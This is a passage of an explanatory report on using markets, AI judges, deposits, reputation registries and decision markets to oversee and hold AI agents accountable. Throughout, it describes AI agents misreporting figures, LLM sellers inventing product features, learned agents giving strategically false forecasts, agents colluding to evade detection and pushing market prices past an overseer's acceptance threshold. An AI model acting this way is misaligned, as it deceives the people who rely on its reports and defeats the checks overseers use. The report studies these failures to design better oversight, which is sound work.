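| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split | High | 46 | 56.5% |
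| Split | Low | 165 | 58.2% |

Kota would accept the models' answer only when they are unanimous and confident, and pass the remaining questions to human judges. Passing on only the split votes would miss more than half of the errors, because the models agreed on 114 of the 203 wrong answers. Adding the confidence test would reduce the number of wrong answers accepted to 12. People would still have to decide 626 questions, or 53% of the total. The rule may also do worse on new questions, because Kota chose and tested it on the same ones. A forged source could make all three models confident and wrong, since they read the same evidence. Kota leaves testing for this to future work, and suggests letting the models say that the evidence is insufficient.

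### Appeals and the final decision

Both studies scored AI judges by comparing their rulings with those of existing judges, so the scores don't measure accuracy if the existing rulings are wrong. In a dispute about a computation, anyone can check the referee's ruling by rerunning the disputed step. For questions of judgement, the usual remedy is an appeal to more judges or different ones.

In Kleros, each appeal doubles the jury and adds one juror, so a case that starts with 3 jurors can go to 7, then 15, then 31. If each juror costs £10 and whoever appeals pays the fee, an agent with £200 at stake and an even chance of winning would pay £70 for the first appeal but not £150 for the second. Mistakes over small sums would stand, while someone with a large bet on the case could afford to continue. A larger jury also helps little if its members share a misunderstanding, as Kota's models often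 did. Evidence markets keep appeals cheap by sending them back to the same judge, which may repeat its mistake.

Appeals on Polymarket can end with the company itself. Its staff resolved disputes in its first years, and it began passing them to UMA in early 2022, when it reached a settlement with a US regulator. According to Mint, the change strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform outside the scope of US regulation. Polymarket has still overruled UMA on rare occasions. *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised*, a blog post from Gensyn, the company behind Verde, says that Polymarket can also "clarify" almost any part of a bet's rules until the final settlement. Someone will also have to decide which source settles each bet in Polymarket's next version, which it began testing in October 2026. That version can also take outcomes from Chainlink, another data service,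 and from other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026).

Handing the decision to a crowd can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Polymarket disclaims responsibility for disputes in its terms of use, and most UMA voters are anonymous. One trader who lost $567 betting on whether Israel and Hezbollah would agree a ceasefire complained to the token holders, without success, that they had misread the rules. On Kalshi, by contrast, traders who lose a disputed bet know which company made the decision.

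Delay also limits these procedures. A two-hour challenge period followed by a vote of up to four days may be acceptable for a revenue figure, because the company can correct the figure before publishing the report. But a later ruling could not restore a deleted database, so an agent would have to wait through the full challenge period before deleting one, even if nobody objected.

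## Tracing harm to an agent and making it pay

A ruling that Agent C misreported the revenue settles who was at fault, but it does not by itself hold anyone to account. Accountability also requires a record showing that the figure came from Agent C, a lasting identity that links the agent to a legal owner, and a penalty that the agent or its owner has reason to avoid. An accurate market price does not provide the record, the identity or the penalty.

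### The market as one of four layers

Tomašev and colleagues set out rules to meet these needs in a market where agents hire and pay one another. Every agent would have an unforgeable cryptographic identifier in a central directory, and could not enter the market until someone had verified its owner's legal identity. The same would apply to agents that other agents create. A ledger that agents could add to but not alter would record their transactions and decisions, so an overseer could trace a harmful result to its source.

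Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would place a deposit in escrow with a neutral holder. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. The agent could also lose its credentials and therefore its access to the market. AI judges would decide whether finished work met the terms of a contract, because a program that releases payments automatically cannot assess the quality of a report.

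Some harms fall on agents outside the contract. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues would charge it a fee that rises with the similarity between its entry and those already there. They concede that duplicates are sometimes useful, so the fee would need a separate estimate of what information is worth for each kind of problem. They also suggest circuit breakers that would slow or halt trading, for example when transactions surge. Since agents may learn to stay just below a known limit, the operator would keep the limits secret and vary them.

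Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments on their proposal and acknowledge that many of its measures are not yet fully developed. Other researchers have studied a live registry of agents' identities and ratings, tested a reputation penalty in simulated markets, and measured the accuracy of AI judges. Deposits are already routine on blockchain services such as UMA. Fees for harm to others are only an idea so far, and work on circuit breakers for agents has barely begun.

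The market is also only one of four layers in the proposal. The other three are minimum safety standards for each agent, including a reliable way to shut it down; live monitoring, with certified human overseers who can intervene; and outside regulation, including liability law and insurance. Tomašev and colleagues expect no single measure to be enough, and rely on the layers failing for different reasons. Even the market layer has a central directory, an overseer that can confiscate deposits, and a switch that stops trading. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some central enforcement is necessary, and warn that whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or use them against others.

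### Identities and ratings in a live registry

ERC-8004, a blockchain standard, provides part of this scheme by giving each agent a public identity and letting others rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its use on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

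The registry does not establish who is legally responsible for an agent. Each identity is a token that its holder can transfer, so a good record can pass to a new owner. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should link an agent's operator, software version, control over payments, permitted tasks and past behaviour. The software version matters because an owner can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name, leaving it with ratings earned by the previous system.

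Anyone can submit a rating without a deposit or proof of having dealt with the agent. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The registry sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, so a single entry can move a simple average to any value. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of

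(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the average to *t*. An agent with 99 ratings that average 90 would fall to 10 after a single rating of −7,910. The standard itself warns against taking a simple average and expects users to choose reviewers they trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

They classed 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups of accounts. Removing those reviewers' ratings would leave 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no valid rating. ERC-8004 also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but that registry was not operating on any of the three blockchains. A permanent public record is therefore of little use if nobody verifies the entries or the people behind them.

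### Walking away from a bad reputation

An agent that can easily start again under a new name has less reason to protect the old one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. In the model, a good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more future income to lose but also more of its clients' money to steal.

Suppose an agent handles £1,000 for its clients in a month, earns a 5% fee, and could steal half of the money. It would earn £50 from honest work, or £500 from theft, less the £100 it costs to set up again under a new identity. If the agent also loses its deposit when it steals, a deposit of more than £350 makes theft less profitable than honest work, even for an agent that ignores the future. A smaller deposit is enough if the agent expects years of business and would need a long time to rebuild its reputation. But a deposit ties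 up money that an honest agent could use elsewhere, so it makes honest work more expensive and can change how much effort the agent puts into quality. Linking each identity to a legal owner addresses the problem more directly, because the owner can no longer get a fresh start by using a new name.

### How large a deposit must be

The thief in that example always loses its deposit, but real misconduct often goes unnoticed. Let *G* be the agent's gain from a forbidden act, *d* the probability that someone catches it, and *S* the deposit it then loses. The agent's expected profit from the act is

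*G* − *dS*

which is negative only if *S* is greater than *G*/*d*. If the act gains £100 and the probability of detection is 0.2, the deposit must exceed £500.

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for exposing false claims in supply chains, gives this condition and a weaker one for cases where detection also cancels the gain. In those cases the agent keeps its £100 only if it escapes detection, so the deposit has to exceed *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*, or £400. Both conditions assume an agent that acts once and cares only about its expected profit. A smaller deposit can deter an agent that dislikes risk or hopes for repeat business, but a larger one is needed if the lie also wins the agent future customers.

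The operator has to guess *d*, and a wrong guess can leave the deposit far too small. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, uses a range of 0.33 to 0.67 for one level of checking, which implies a deposit of about £150 to £300 for the same £100 gain. For agents that manipulate timing, it estimates *d* at about zero under one kind of check and over 0.9 under another. Where detection is impossible, no deposit is large enough. Agents can also lower *d* by covering for one another. If they reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05, the necessary deposit rises from £500 to £2,000.

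Judges can also punish honest agents by mistake. If they wrongly confiscate the deposit in 2% of honest tasks, an honest agent with £500 at stake expects to lose £10 per task. Unless the work pays at least £10 more than it costs, honest agents are better off declining it. Over 50 tasks, an honest agent also has a 64% chance of losing the full £500 at least once, which a small firm might not survive.

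Wrongful findings also weaken deterrence, because honest agents are sometimes penalised too. In the system of deposits for learning agents in *BE-CTDE* (2026), deterrence depends on how much more often cheats lose their deposits than honest agents do. In this example the difference is 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18, so the deposit must exceed £100/0.18, or about £556. The system also pays a bonus to agents that pass, partly from the deposits that others lose. A bonus of about £11 per task would let an honest agent break even. Cheats are more likely to miss the bonus, so the deposit could fall slightly, to about £545.

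An operator can return a wrongly confiscated deposit only if it still has the money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) stresses that nobody can reverse a completed blockchain transaction. An appeal would therefore be almost worthless if a program paid out the deposit at once, so the operator would do better to hold the money until the appeal period ends.

### Harm beyond the deposit

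The formula for the deposit includes the agent's gain but not the damage to others. Suppose Agent D saves £100 of computing by skipping a test, and its faulty code destroys data worth £1 million. A deposit of £500 may be enough to deter Agent D from deliberately skipping tests, but it covers only 0.05% of the loss. It also does little to prevent accidents the agent did not foresee. A deposit of £1 million would cover the loss, but few firms could afford it, and at a 2% error rate honest agents would lose an average of £20,000 per task.

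Tomašev and colleagues propose insurance for such cases. Premiums would rise with the risk of an agent's role and tasks, and insurers could refuse to cover agents with poor safeguards, which would keep them out of the market. Insurers would then have to judge how safe each agent is, much as a central overseer does. Payment also cannot undo some harms, such as a leak of private records, so an operator would still need to block certain actions in advance.

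The law can hold a company liable for harm that many of its employees caused together, without dividing the blame among them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar legal structures for groups of agents. When one company runs all the agents, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident, the company is known. Confiscating deposits would penalise it only if an outsider received the money. Otherwise the money would just move from one of the company's accounts to another.

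### Whether a penalty changes the agent

An AI agent may have no use for money, but losing a deposit can still change its behaviour if its owner responds by retraining, restricting or replacing it, or if training turns the loss into a lower reward. A model may also adjust during a task when told that it has lost something. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this last possibility with language models that sell products.

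Yang and colleagues built simulated markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Thirty sellers competed in each market over five or six rounds, and the researchers ran each test in thirty markets. The sellers used Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each seller received some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, and wrote its own listing. The researchers measured what share of the features that sellers added were false. In a preliminary test, this share was between 63% and 80% under competitive pressure, even though the prompt included an instruction to be honest.

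The simulated platform could not check the claims. It saw only complaints, including mistaken ones from satisfied buyers, and used them to lower a seller's reputation, which in turn reduced its sales. If *r* is the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, and *D* its complaint rate, the penalty is

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

The constant *c* sets the severity of the penalty. The allowance *τ* exempts complaint rates up to 0.075, which is one and a half times the rate of mistaken complaints against an honest seller. With *λ* at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with no reputation. Yang and colleagues chose this slope because they assume that buyers check trusted sellers less and so complain less when misled.

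The allowance solved the problem of wrongful penalties in these markets. Honest sellers kept all their sales with it, compared with 89% under the same rule without it, 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under three established methods of scoring reputation. The allowance also lets a careful liar escape penalties by staying just below the limit. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a seller would mislead only 2.3% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. When they told the models to exploit the allowance, the models lied too much and lost reputation, but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers, much more than a careful liar would.

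Yang and colleagues compared four conditions to find out whether the penalty changed what sellers wrote. In one, a seller whose score had just fallen received a note with instructions to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have lowered them. The note did not mention honesty. In two others, sellers received a neutral note at the same moments. The results below are from the version where a seller remembers the lesson for the rest of the run.

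| Penalty | Message to the seller | Reduction in the false share |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | Neutral note | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Yes | Neutral note | About 0 beyond the neutral note alone |
| Yes | Note about reputation and sales | 0.17 to 0.62 beyond the neutral note alone |

The penalty alone barely affected the sellers. With the note about reputation and sales, the false share fell by 0.57 for Gemma and 0.62 for Llama, the two open models, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the other two. When sellers did not retain the lesson, they resumed lying once their reputations recovered. Explaining in every prompt how lying would reduce their sales was less effective and left the false share near 0.5.

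Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, but the note may explain more of the change. They report that when the note appeared in every round, sellers became honest even where lying cost them nothing. The penalty may have served mainly to trigger the note. The platform could not rely on the note, because the seller's owner would have to install it. A real owner might well do so to protect sales, in which case the penalty would work by influencing the owner.

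A reputation penalty can protect buyers even if the agent learns nothing, because it sends customers to other sellers. But every seller in the comparison of penalty rules had the note, so the experiment does not show how much the penalty would protect buyers without it. The models are also much less capable than the best of 2026, and none trained on its losses. A model that trained on its losses might learn to be honest, or to mislead buyers in ways that produce fewer complaints.

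### Making sure someone could have prevented the harm

A penalty requires an agent that deserves it, and some ways of dividing work leave no such agent. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent could have guaranteed that no harm would occur, whatever the others did. A responsibility gap exists when at least one possible harmful outcome has no responsible agent.

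In one example, three factories must each dump their waste into one of two lakes. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. The factories choose in order. If factory 1 picks A and factory 2 picks C, factory 3 will kill fish whichever lake it uses. No factory is responsible, because factory 3 had no safe choice and neither of the others could have guaranteed a good result without factory 3's help.

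Putting factories 2 and 3 under one company closes the responsibility gap. Whatever factory 1 does, that company can send the other two loads to the two remaining lakes, so it is responsible if any fish die. Combining factories 1 and 2 instead would not help, because factory 3 could still kill fish even if the first two loads were sent safely.

Peer *k*-oversight extends this idea by requiring at least *k* agents to be responsible for every harmful outcome, so one-oversight means there is no gap in responsibility. In a larger example, six factories take turns dumping waste into three lakes, and four loads in one lake kill its fish. If one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either can prevent the harm by spreading its own loads across the lakes. Both are therefore responsible if fish die, and the arrangement has two-oversight. One rogue agent cannot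 cause the harm as long as the other plays safe.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents achieves it too. They also give an algorithm that quickly finds such a division or shows that none exists. For the three factories, no division gives two-oversight. So adding agents doesn't by itself make a group more accountable, and an operator may do better to give a few agents control over the right decisions.

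In the financial workflow, the operator could require Agents A, C and D each to approve the report before publication. Any of them could block a false report by refusing, so all three would be responsible if one were published. But the definition ignores what an agent knows, so Agent A would count as responsible even if it had no way to tell that the revenue figure was wrong. An agent that refused every report would never be responsible for harm, though the company would never publish anything. The method also needs a complete map of the possible decisions and their outcomes. An operator could draw one up for an approval procedure, but hardly for 1,200 agents improvising on a message board.

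An earlier paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), proves that in yes/no decisions where everyone sees the earlier moves, only an "elected dictatorship" avoids a responsibility gap. In an elected dictatorship, the group's choices lead to one agent that then decides alone. The paper's condition requires someone to be responsible whichever way the decision goes. Mohsen and Naumov require this only for harmful outcomes, so several agents with a veto can satisfy their condition.

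Researchers also disagree about whether shared responsibility is desirable. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) examines the opposite worry, that responsibility spreads over several agents, and proves that only an elected dictatorship prevents this as well. Two-oversight is designed to share responsibility so that one agent can stop another's mistake, but it does not settle how to divide a penalty between them. If three agents approve a false report and each loses only a third of the deposit, each has less reason to check the figures than if it stood to lose the whole amount.

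## Letting market prices choose actions

Besides judging claims and penalising mistakes, an overseer has to choose between actions. To decide which of two models to deploy, for example, it needs a forecast for each, although it will see the result of only one. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for such choices. A decision market runs a separate prediction market for each action, in which traders forecast how likely the action is to succeed if the overseer takes it. The overseer takes the action with the best closing forecast, settles the bets on it when the result is known, and cancels the bets on the other actions.

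Hanson later extended the idea to government under the name futarchy. Voters would choose how to measure national welfare, and the government would adopt the policies that traders expected to raise it. An overseer of AI agents could likewise define success and leave the agents to forecast which action would achieve it. But a poor definition would lead to bad choices. If success means a month with no reported errors, for example, an action that makes errors harder to notice will look good.

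### The option nobody tests

Suppose the company wants to replace Agent C, which misread the revenue figure, with model X or model Y. Success means a month without a wrong figure in a published report. The market's opening forecasts are a 0.8 chance of success for X and 0.6 for Y, and it pays traders £1,000 times any reduction they make in the Brier penalty. The last trader has tested X and knows that X's chance of success is 0.5, but agrees with the forecast for Y.

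If this trader honestly lowers the forecast for X to 0.5, the company deploys Y and cancels the bets on X. The trader earns nothing, because it did not improve the forecast for Y. But if it also lowers the forecast for Y to 0.4, which it knows is wrong, the company deploys X, the worse model. The trader then expects to earn £1,000 × (0.8 − 0.5)² = £90 for correcting the forecast for X, and it loses nothing by lying about Y, because the company cancels those bets.

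Othman and Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010, and *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) works through a similar case of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The trick works best for the last trader, because a later trader that knew the truth about Y could earn £40 by restoring the forecast for Y to 0.6, which would also make the company choose Y.

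A single forecaster rewarded for accuracy has another reason to mislead, because some actions have more predictable results than others. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes Othman and Sandholm's example of one action that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecast scores −0.69 on average if the decision-maker takes the better action and −0.56 if it takes the worse one, whose failure is easier to predict. The forecaster therefore gains by claiming that the better action has only a 0.2 chance of success, so that the decision-maker takes the worse one. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

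### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues address this problem by giving every action some chance of being selected and dividing each payment by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be marked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

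Suppose the company deploys the market's favourite with probability 0.9 and the other model, Y, with probability 0.1. The trader can now lose money by lying about Y, because the company may deploy Y and will then multiply the trader's loss by ten.

| Last trader's report | Favourite | Expected payment if the company cancels losing bets | Expected payment with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 0.5, Y 0.6 (honest) | Y | £0 | £90 |
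| X 0.5, Y 0.4 (false) | X | £90 | £50 |

The company can look at the closing forecasts before it sets each action's probability of being chosen, and it can set its preferred action's probability as close to 1 as it likes. But every other action must have a probability above zero, because traders have no reason to forecast an action's results accurately if the company is certain not to take it.

In this example, random choice lowers the chance of success only from 0.60 to 0.59. It is far more harmful if one of the options might destroy a customer's records. Making that option very unlikely to be selected raises the operator's largest possible loss. *Decision Markets Implementations* (Wang, 2023) describes how this loss grows with the inverse of the smallest selection probability. If the forecast for X falls from 0.8 to 0 and X then fails, the company owes £6,400 if X had a one-in-ten chance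 of selection and £640,000 if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance. Traders' possible losses grow in the same way.

Hudson doubts that people could commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, or would know the exact probabilities they were using. An overseer could remove dangerous options before the market opens, but it would then have to identify them without the market's help.

Chen and colleagues show one of two ways to avoid the random draw. A decision-maker can ask a single expert to recommend an action and pay the expert according to the result, for example with a share of the profit. The expert then does best by recommending the most profitable action. This method requires the company to put a value on every outcome, and it does not combine what several agents know.

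The other way is to have agents forecast something that the company will learn whichever action it takes. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the decision-maker has private information related to the outcome, and agents are scored on how well they predict that information. The company could privately test both models on 100 old filings, pay traders for predicting the results, and then always deploy the model that looks better. Wang reports that in simulations this did as well as a perfect reasoner with all the agents' information. The method borrows from peer prediction and has a similar weakness. If the old filings contain no unusual units, the traders have no reason to reveal that a model misreads such units.

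### Learning agents in a decision market

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), from Massey University in New Zealand, simulates agents that learn to trade in a decision market. There are two urns, and each is either a red type, in which two thirds of the balls are red, or a blue type, in which one third are red. The decision-maker wants to pick a red-type urn. Each agent draws one ball, sees the previous agent's forecasts for both urns and then reports its own forecasts. The decision-maker chooses the more promising urn with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, then pays the agents using the logarithmic version of Chen and colleagues' rule.

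Wang and Pfeiffer compared this market with a central learner that saw every ball. They ran both with 3, 5, 9 and 15 balls, which meant up to 15 agents in the market. The error of both systems, measured against a perfect reasoner with all the information, fell close to zero. The two systems chose a red-type urn about equally often, but less often than the perfect reasoner, because the random draw sometimes selected the worse urn.

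Wang and Pfeiffer compared how fast the systems learned by counting the training steps each needed to bring the squared error below 0.005, which corresponds to an error of about 5 percentage points on each urn. The central learner needed more steps as the number of balls rose, while the market needed the same number of steps regardless of how many agents it had. The market therefore needs fewer training steps when there are many signals, but it does not necessarily need less computation, because every agent updates its own weights at each step. A market of 15 agents makes 15 times as many updates per step as the central learner.

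The task also suits a market unusually well because each ball is independent evidence of the same strength. An agent only has to learn to raise or lower the log-odds for its urn by a fixed amount. Agents that read the same filings, by contrast, would have overlapping evidence and would need to work out how much of it earlier forecasts already reflected.

Wang and Pfeiffer then removed the random draw, so that the decision-maker always chose the favourite. An agent trading alone usually still learned to be honest, but in some runs, after drawing a red ball from one urn, it learned to understate the chances of the other, which it knew nothing about. Lying would also have been profitable after a blue ball, but only if the lie was large enough to change the choice. Smaller lies lost money, so agents that learned by small adjustments never found the large one. With three agents, the first exaggerated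 the chances of both urns and the other two corrected it. The closing forecast was as accurate as with the random draw, but the first agent took by far the largest share of the rewards. These results offer limited reassurance about language models, which can work out a large lie in advance rather than reach it by small steps.

### Correlation and effect

Even an honest forecast can lead to the wrong choice if it reflects why people take an action as well as what the action does. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a market on whether the economy will be weak if the Democrats win an election. Voters may elect them because the economy is already weak, so the answer can be yes even if a Democratic victory does no harm.

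The same thing can happen when a company decides whether a person should review an agent's reports. Suppose half of its agents have a hidden flaw. With review, a flawed agent succeeds 60% of the time and a sound one 95%. Without review, the figures are 30% and 90%. The company's engineers have some idea which agents are flawed, and they order a review for 80% of the flawed agents and 20% of the sound ones. Traders who know all these figures but not which agents are flawed will correctly forecast a 67% chance of success with review and 78% without it, which makes review look harmful even though it helps both kinds of agent.

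The difficulty arises because the engineers' choice depends on something the traders cannot see. Prediction markets can answer some causal questions if the overseer chooses at random, so Alexander goes too far in writing that they cannot answer such questions because they can pay only on events that people observe. Chen and colleagues' payments remove the bias if the overseer sets the probabilities from the published forecasts alone and nobody overrides the draw.

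Alexander suggests asking AI forecasters for many narrower forecasts instead. Separate forecasts for flawed and sound agents would show that review helps. Ten yes/no factors like this create 1,024 combinations, too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a model. The method works only if someone thinks of the right factors. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but knows of no study of how well it works.

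Alexander says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand them, though Alexander gives no figures. The experts he spoke to thought the systems still trailed the best human forecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement. The institute is preparing a new test and is also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

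### Forecasts that alter their outcome

A published forecast can change the event it describes. In Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the forecast is *p*, the chance of a run becomes

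*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all honest, because announcing any one of them makes it the true probability of a bank run. But none of them is the AI's best report under the Brier score, which is designed to reward accuracy but here gives the AI an incentive to cause a run. An honest forecast of 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.09. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance of one rises to about 0.95 and the expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest it can achieve.

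Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts influence outcomes smoothly, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one. For a yes/no question, an operator who knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the outcome can design a scoring rule that makes the highest-scoring forecast's error arbitrarily small. But these rules reward accuracy at some probabilities exponentially more than at others, so a model trained on them might forecast well when the probability is near two thirds and badly when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10.

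*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourage it in a model with audits.

Another remedy is to make the forecaster ignore its own influence on the outcome. It can repeatedly adjust its forecast to the outcomes that its previous forecast produced, treating those outcomes as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such training leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. They also show that a market of many small traders ends close to an honest forecast, because no trader can move the outcome much alone. But neither method selects the best honest forecast. In the bank example, the process could settle at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it began.

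AI agents can also influence outcomes by acting. A trader that has bet against model X could corrupt one of its input files. Chen and colleagues cite scoring rules by Shi and co-authors that give forecasters a reason to take only helpful actions, but the rules are meant for forecasters whose influence the designer has foreseen.

### Competition between forecasters

Hudson proposes making two or more forecasters compete. Each earns its own accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores, and the decision-maker takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any of them. An easily predicted outcome raises every forecaster's score equally, so none gains by steering the decision towards such an outcome.

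Suppose two forecasters both know that model X has a 0.5 chance of success and model Y has a 0.6 chance. If both report 0.4 for Y so that the company will choose X, either can switch to reporting 0.6. The company then chooses Y, and the honest forecaster beats its rival by 0.04. If both instead put X's chance at 0.8, either can switch to reporting 0.5. The company still chooses X because of the other's forecast, and the honest forecaster wins by 0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it, without needing to choose actions at random. Among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve this.

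The forecasts for rejected actions may still be wrong. An operator that wants those forecasts to be accurate too can choose at random among the actions it finds acceptable, so it never has to take a catastrophic one. The method also works with many options, because the operator can ask forecasters to compare two halves of the list, then split the better half and repeat. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

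Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A model trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision towards predictable actions. Its average accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster than training in which forecasts had no influence on the decision.

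The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but in the original example only one trader had tested X. If that trader competed with an uninformed rival, the rival would still put X at 0.8 and the company would choose X. Averaging the two forecasts would give 0.65 for X, still above 0.6 for Y. The informed trader would win by 0.09 for being right about X, but the company would again deploy the worse model. Hudson found no dishonesty in simulations where the two forecasts differed slightly, but a company has most to gain from a market when its agents know very different things.

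## Manipulation, collusion and shared errors

Hudson's competing forecasters correct one another because each wants to beat the rest and each knows the truth. AI agents may not meet either condition. An agent with an outside reason to mislead may accept a loss on its forecasts, and rivals may earn more by colluding than by competing. If all the agents make the same mistake, none can correct it. Gho and colleagues claim that trade among agents provides robustness, but that depends on how well markets handle these problems.

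### Paying to move a price

Suppose Agent C's owner wants the company to publish the financial report, and buys contracts on the revenue figure to make it look reliable. The market uses Hanson's market maker with *b* = 100, and the purchases push the price from 0.5, the true probability, to 0.7. A trader that knows the true probability can expect to earn 8.7 by pushing the price back to 0.5, and the owner can expect to lose the same amount.

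Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In their model, one trader wants the price to be close to a target that the others don't know. The others correct for the bias they expect, so the average target doesn't affect the price. The rest of the manipulator's trading is unpredictable and unrelated to the facts. Informed traders profit from it, which gives more traders a reason to become informed, so average accuracy can rise. In a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson welcomes rich manipulators with political aims into markets on climate change.

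Laboratory evidence supports part of this argument. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) offered some traders extra pay for a higher median price. The other traders expected the bias and allowed for it, and prices stayed as accurate as before. But the theory assumes that traders are indifferent to risk, have unlimited budgets, pay nothing to trade and know how strongly the manipulator wants to move the price. Few of these assumptions hold in a small market where nobody suspects manipulation.

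### Small pushes that last

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) experimented on 817 yes/no markets on Manifold, a website whose users trade in a play currency that they could at the time convert into donations to charity. They randomly assigned each market to have its price pushed up by 5 percentage points, pushed down by 5 points or left alone. The average market had 27 traders, and no push cost more than about $2.

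The bets opened a 10-point gap between the markets they raised and the markets they lowered. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of it by then. In a smaller experiment, in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, prices also recovered only partly during the week measured.

One likely reason is that small errors are barely worth correcting. Under Hanson's rule with *b* = 100, a trader earns 8.7 on average for undoing a push from 0.5 to 0.7, but only 0.5 for undoing a push from 0.5 to 0.55, which is too little for most traders to research the question. Rasooly and Rozzi also suggest that a small push leaves the price plausible, so other traders may take it as information. In their simulations, eleven traders with fixed beliefs eventually undid about 40% of a push, while traders who adopted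 the market price as their own belief undid none of it.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. Markets with at least the median number of traders closed 33% of the gap in a week, compared with 17% for the others. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, closed 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, perhaps because traders had another estimate to compare with the price. Both differences fall just short of conventional statistical significance, and Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so something else may explain the differences.

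An overseer might accept any figure with a price above 0.9 without checking it. If the honest price is 0.87, an agent can then get the figure accepted by pushing the price to 0.92, at an expected cost of only 1.45. The overseer could check some high-priced figures at random, so that no price guarantees acceptance.

### A trader with a large budget

Larger pushes are easier to notice but require more money. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated 100 bettors and one "whale", a trader with a large budget and a fixed, mistaken belief. They also derived a simple formula for the resulting error in the price once it settles:

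price error = *ρ* × (*W* − *η*)

Here *ρ* is the whale's share of all the money, *W* is the price it thinks is right and *η* is the true probability. The formula assumes that the other bettors are right on average.

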